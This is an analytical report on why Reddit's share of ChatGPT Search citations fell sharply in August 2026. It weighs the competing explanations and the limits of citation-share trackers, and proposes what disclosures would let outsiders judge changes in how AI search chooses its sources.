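Less than three months later, Reddit's average share of ChatGPT Search citations fell by 86.4%, from 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August to 0.52% between 14 and 17 August, according to Promptwatch data reported in Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained*. The share fell in two steps, from almost 4% to about 2.5% on 8 August, and to below 1% on 14 August.

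Promptwatch called the size of the drop provisional because it couldn't rule out an error in its own data collection. A second company's figures make it less likely that such an error explains the whole drop. Brandlight's *The August Citation Shift* (2026), a study of 425,000 prompts, reports that Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell 88.9% between 9 and 16 August. The drop was smaller in Google's products. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) cites Promptwatch figures showing a drop of 11% in AI Overviews and 31% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

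### Possible causes of the August fall

The most common explanation is that OpenAI changed how ChatGPT searches. While preparing an answer, ChatGPT sends several queries to a search system, some with the "site:" operator, which limits a search to one website. Promptwatch found that the share of queries with this operator jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% on 8 August, the day of Reddit's first drop. But the share then stayed at about that level, so the change doesn't explain why the larger drop came six days later.

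Trackers disagree about whether ChatGPT began searching this way in general. DEJAN, a search marketing firm whose data contained 196,692 queries, found the operator in only 0.14% of OpenAI's queries in August and saw no change on 8 August. The firm thinks the trackers disagree because they use different kinds of prompts.

Part of the first drop in Reddit's share of citations could be due to ChatGPT listing more sources per answer. Searchable's *ChatGPT's research depth doubled* reports that on 8 August, the number of consulted pages ChatGPT showed per answer rose from 11.6 to 22.5. Consulted pages aren't the same as citations, but if citations had grown at the same rate, Reddit's share would have fallen from 3.83% to about 2% even if ChatGPT had kept every Reddit link. Longer source lists could therefore explain a fall to 2.5%, but not a fall to 0.52%.

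OpenAI has revealed very little. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a release note in which OpenAI promised that an update would make ChatGPT "more reliable with facts" and its answers more focused. He looked for a new instruction in ChatGPT's hidden system prompt that discouraged the use of Reddit, and didn't find one. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI didn't respond to the technology site Gizmodo's request for comment. The only evidence of a reply is second-hand. *The internet's most-cited source vanished from ChatGPT in four days*, a blog post by the marketing company Something Inc., says OpenAI told reporters that it doesn't set a fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit. Both statements could be true even if OpenAI had greatly reduced Reddit's weight.

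Outsiders can easily settle on the wrong cause for a fall in citations, as an earlier case shows. In September 2025, ChatGPT suddenly cited both Reddit and Wikipedia far less, according to Semrush's *The Most-Cited Domains in AI* (2025). *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports that Reddit's share fell from roughly 10% to 2%. Many analysts blamed Google, which had just stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once. Reddit threads often sit deep in those results, so a company that bought Google results for ChatGPT might no longer have reached them. Semrush thought this change was probably too small to explain the whole fall, and suggested that OpenAI may also have rebalanced its sources on purpose. A year later, nobody outside the companies knows which explanation is right.

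### Searches aimed at chosen forums

ChatGPT still uses Reddit for some answers. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) records a search in which ChatGPT picked out one Reddit forum and allowed posts up to ten years old. That forum supplied six of the answer's eight citations. A single search shows that ChatGPT can do this, but not how often. *ChatGPT* (2026), a log of similar recordings, gives frequencies, but they come from a small sample on a single account.

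The overall fall of 86% in ChatGPT's Reddit citations could come from citing Reddit less on medical questions, on product questions or on both, and these would affect the quality of answers very differently. The change may be an improvement if ChatGPT now uses forums only when the question calls for one, as with a new phone's battery fault.

In *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries*, Ray (2026), a search marketing specialist, thinks OpenAI introduced site-specific searches to reduce spam. This is an informed guess, but it would fit with ChatGPT choosing trusted sites before it searches, which amounts to weighting sources by reliability at the first stage of the pipeline.

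### Government sites up, publishers down

Later trackers found more official sources in ChatGPT's citations. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows*, reports data from Ahrefs, a search software company, showing that government health sites, research sites and regulators rose in ChatGPT's US citation rankings while explainer sites fell. Searchable also found that regulators and standards bodies gained, while review sites that earn commission on sales lost.

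A site can rise in a ranking without being cited more often. When Reddit falls from near the top of a list, every site it drops below moves up one place. Still, two trackers with different methods found a shift towards official sources, as one would expect if OpenAI had given reliability more weight.

*ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* (Crowe, 2026) reported in November that ChatGPT citations to major news publishers had fallen, by 90% in the largest case, while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The stable rankings make it less likely that citations fell because the publishers' pages had become harder to find.

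These falls are hard to reconcile with the idea that ChatGPT now favours reliable sites, since many major publishers have high ratings. OpenAI might prefer a regulator's own announcement to a newspaper's report of it. It might also have changed something unrelated to reliability, such as which publishers' pages its search system can open.

### What companies disclose about source choice

Google discloses the most about its standards. It publishes guidelines for the people it hires to rate search results. These raters judge a page by its trustworthiness above all, and also by the experience, expertise and authority behind it. They apply stricter standards to subjects that can affect people's health, money or safety. Google uses the ratings to test changes to its search systems. A rater's score doesn't directly change a page's ranking, so the guidelines show what Google wants its systems to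 achieve but not how those systems weigh a given site.

OpenAI tells publishers that any public website can appear in ChatGPT's search if it allows OpenAI's crawler, and that no site can secure a top position. It says only that its ranking combines factors meant to surface reliable and relevant information. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to describe the significant views on a disputed subject, particularly those with support from reliable sources. In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be appropriately sceptical of low-quality or unreliable websites.

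None of these documents discloses the weights a company uses or when they change. OpenAI, for example, could cut Reddit's weight by 90% without contradicting anything it has published.

Companies also have commercial reasons to favour some sites. Reddit has licensed its content to OpenAI and Google, in deals reportedly worth about $60–70 million each, according to Klonick and DiResta. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reports that News Corp and Axel Springer have licensed their journalism to AI companies, while *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI over copyright.

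There is little evidence so far that licensing content to an AI company leads to more citations. Reddit's deal with OpenAI didn't prevent the August fall in its citations. *ChatGPT's Search Index Serves Small Sites Too, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's search index treated licensed and unlicensed sites alike. Licensing can still matter indirectly, because a publisher without a deal may block AI crawlers, and a product can't cite pages it can't read.

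AI products also cite their makers' websites. Similarweb's *The Most Cited Domains by LLMs* puts OpenAI's website third among the sites ChatGPT cites, ahead of Reuters. *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in Google AI Mode (November 2026)* (Ong, 2026) puts google.com first, with 23.4%. This could be innocent, since people ask ChatGPT how to use ChatGPT, and Google hosts maps and business listings. But OpenAI's website is a poor source on whether OpenAI's products are safe, so an audit should examine such questions separately.

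### What a citation share can and can't show

Citation shares depend heavily on the questions in the sample. Suppose Reddit receives 10% of ChatGPT's citations on questions about products and 1% on questions about health. A tracker that draws half its citations from each subject will report a share of 5.5%. If it then adds health questions until they supply 90% of the citations, it will report 1.9%. The reported share will have fallen by almost two thirds even though ChatGPT hasn't changed.

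Trackers also calculate citation share differently. SE Ranking divides a site's citations by all citations. BrightEdge counts the share of prompts for which the product cites a site at least once, so its percentages can add up to far more than 100%. Ahrefs divides a site's citations by those of the top sources only. On that measure, Wikipedia led ChatGPT's citations in November with 10.1% (Ong, 2026, *The 50 Most-Cited Websites in ChatGPT (November 2026)*). Comparing that figure with Promptwatch's 3.83% for Reddit therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT cites Wikipedia nearly three times as often.

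Answers without a search have no citations to count. According to Southern's report on the Ahrefs data, most ChatGPT answers to logged-out users involved no search. A tracker such as Promptwatch, which counts only answers with sources, therefore misses a large part of what people read.

An answer may cite a page that didn't shape it, because the model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training. *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* makes this point about the August fall in Reddit citations. ChatGPT may have learned from years of Reddit threads which running shoes people recommend, and it can keep repeating those recommendations without linking to any of the threads.

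A site's average reliability is also a poor guide to the reliability of a particular page. Peec AI, another tracker, found that ChatGPT keeps returning to the same websites but usually to different pages on them. It also found that 64.9% of the page addresses ChatGPT named in its background searches appeared only once. A YouTube citation might lead to a video from a university hospital or from someone selling supplements, and counting citations by website hides the difference.

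A site can also become outdated while AI products continue to cite it. Klonick and DiResta report that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's model, appears not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026, and that more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for review. They quote an estimate of about 356,000 citations to it across AI products. Neither a reliability rating made in March nor the citation count would reveal this problem.

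Despite these limits, shares are useful for detecting change. If a tracker submits the same questions in the same way every day and one site's share falls by 86% in a week, either the product or the tracker's data has probably changed. The figure can't show which, or whether the answers got better or worse.

### What outsiders would need to judge a change

The most useful addition would be a record of the pages ChatGPT found as well as the ones it cited. The table shows how this record would distinguish four possible causes of a fall like Reddit's.

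| Cause | Reddit pages found | Reddit pages cited |
|---|---|---|
| The search system returns Reddit less often | Fewer | Fewer |
| The model picks Reddit less often from what it finds | Same number | Fewer |
| Answers cite more sources in total | Same number | Same number, smaller share |
| The tracker's data collection fails | Same number in OpenAI's logs | Fewer only in the tracker's data |

OpenAI could supply this for a fixed, public set of questions and list the dates when it changed the model, the search system or the instructions that connect them. If it changed two of these on the same day, it could run the new model on the pages the old search had found to show how much each change contributed. Klonick and DiResta contrast the present situation with Wikipedia, where anyone can see each edit and the argument over it.

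Outsiders can do some of this themselves, but only through the product people use. *OpenAI's API Only Partly Matched ChatGPT's Citations, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a test of whether Google results or OpenAI's API could stand in for ChatGPT. Both more often matched the websites ChatGPT cited than the exact pages, so neither would be enough for judging individual sources.

Researchers would also have to grade the answers to learn whether a new weighting is better. They could ask several hundred questions with known answers before and after the change, and report the results by subject, because an overall average could hide a gain in one subject and a loss in another. If accuracy rose from 85% to 90% on medical questions but fell from 80% to 65% on new products, the company should have lowered Reddit's weight for medicine only.

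Companies have a fair reason to keep their exact source weights private, because spammers would use them to get their pages cited. Announcing that a change took place wouldn't help spammers, and showing the details to a few independent researchers who agree to keep them confidential would carry little risk.
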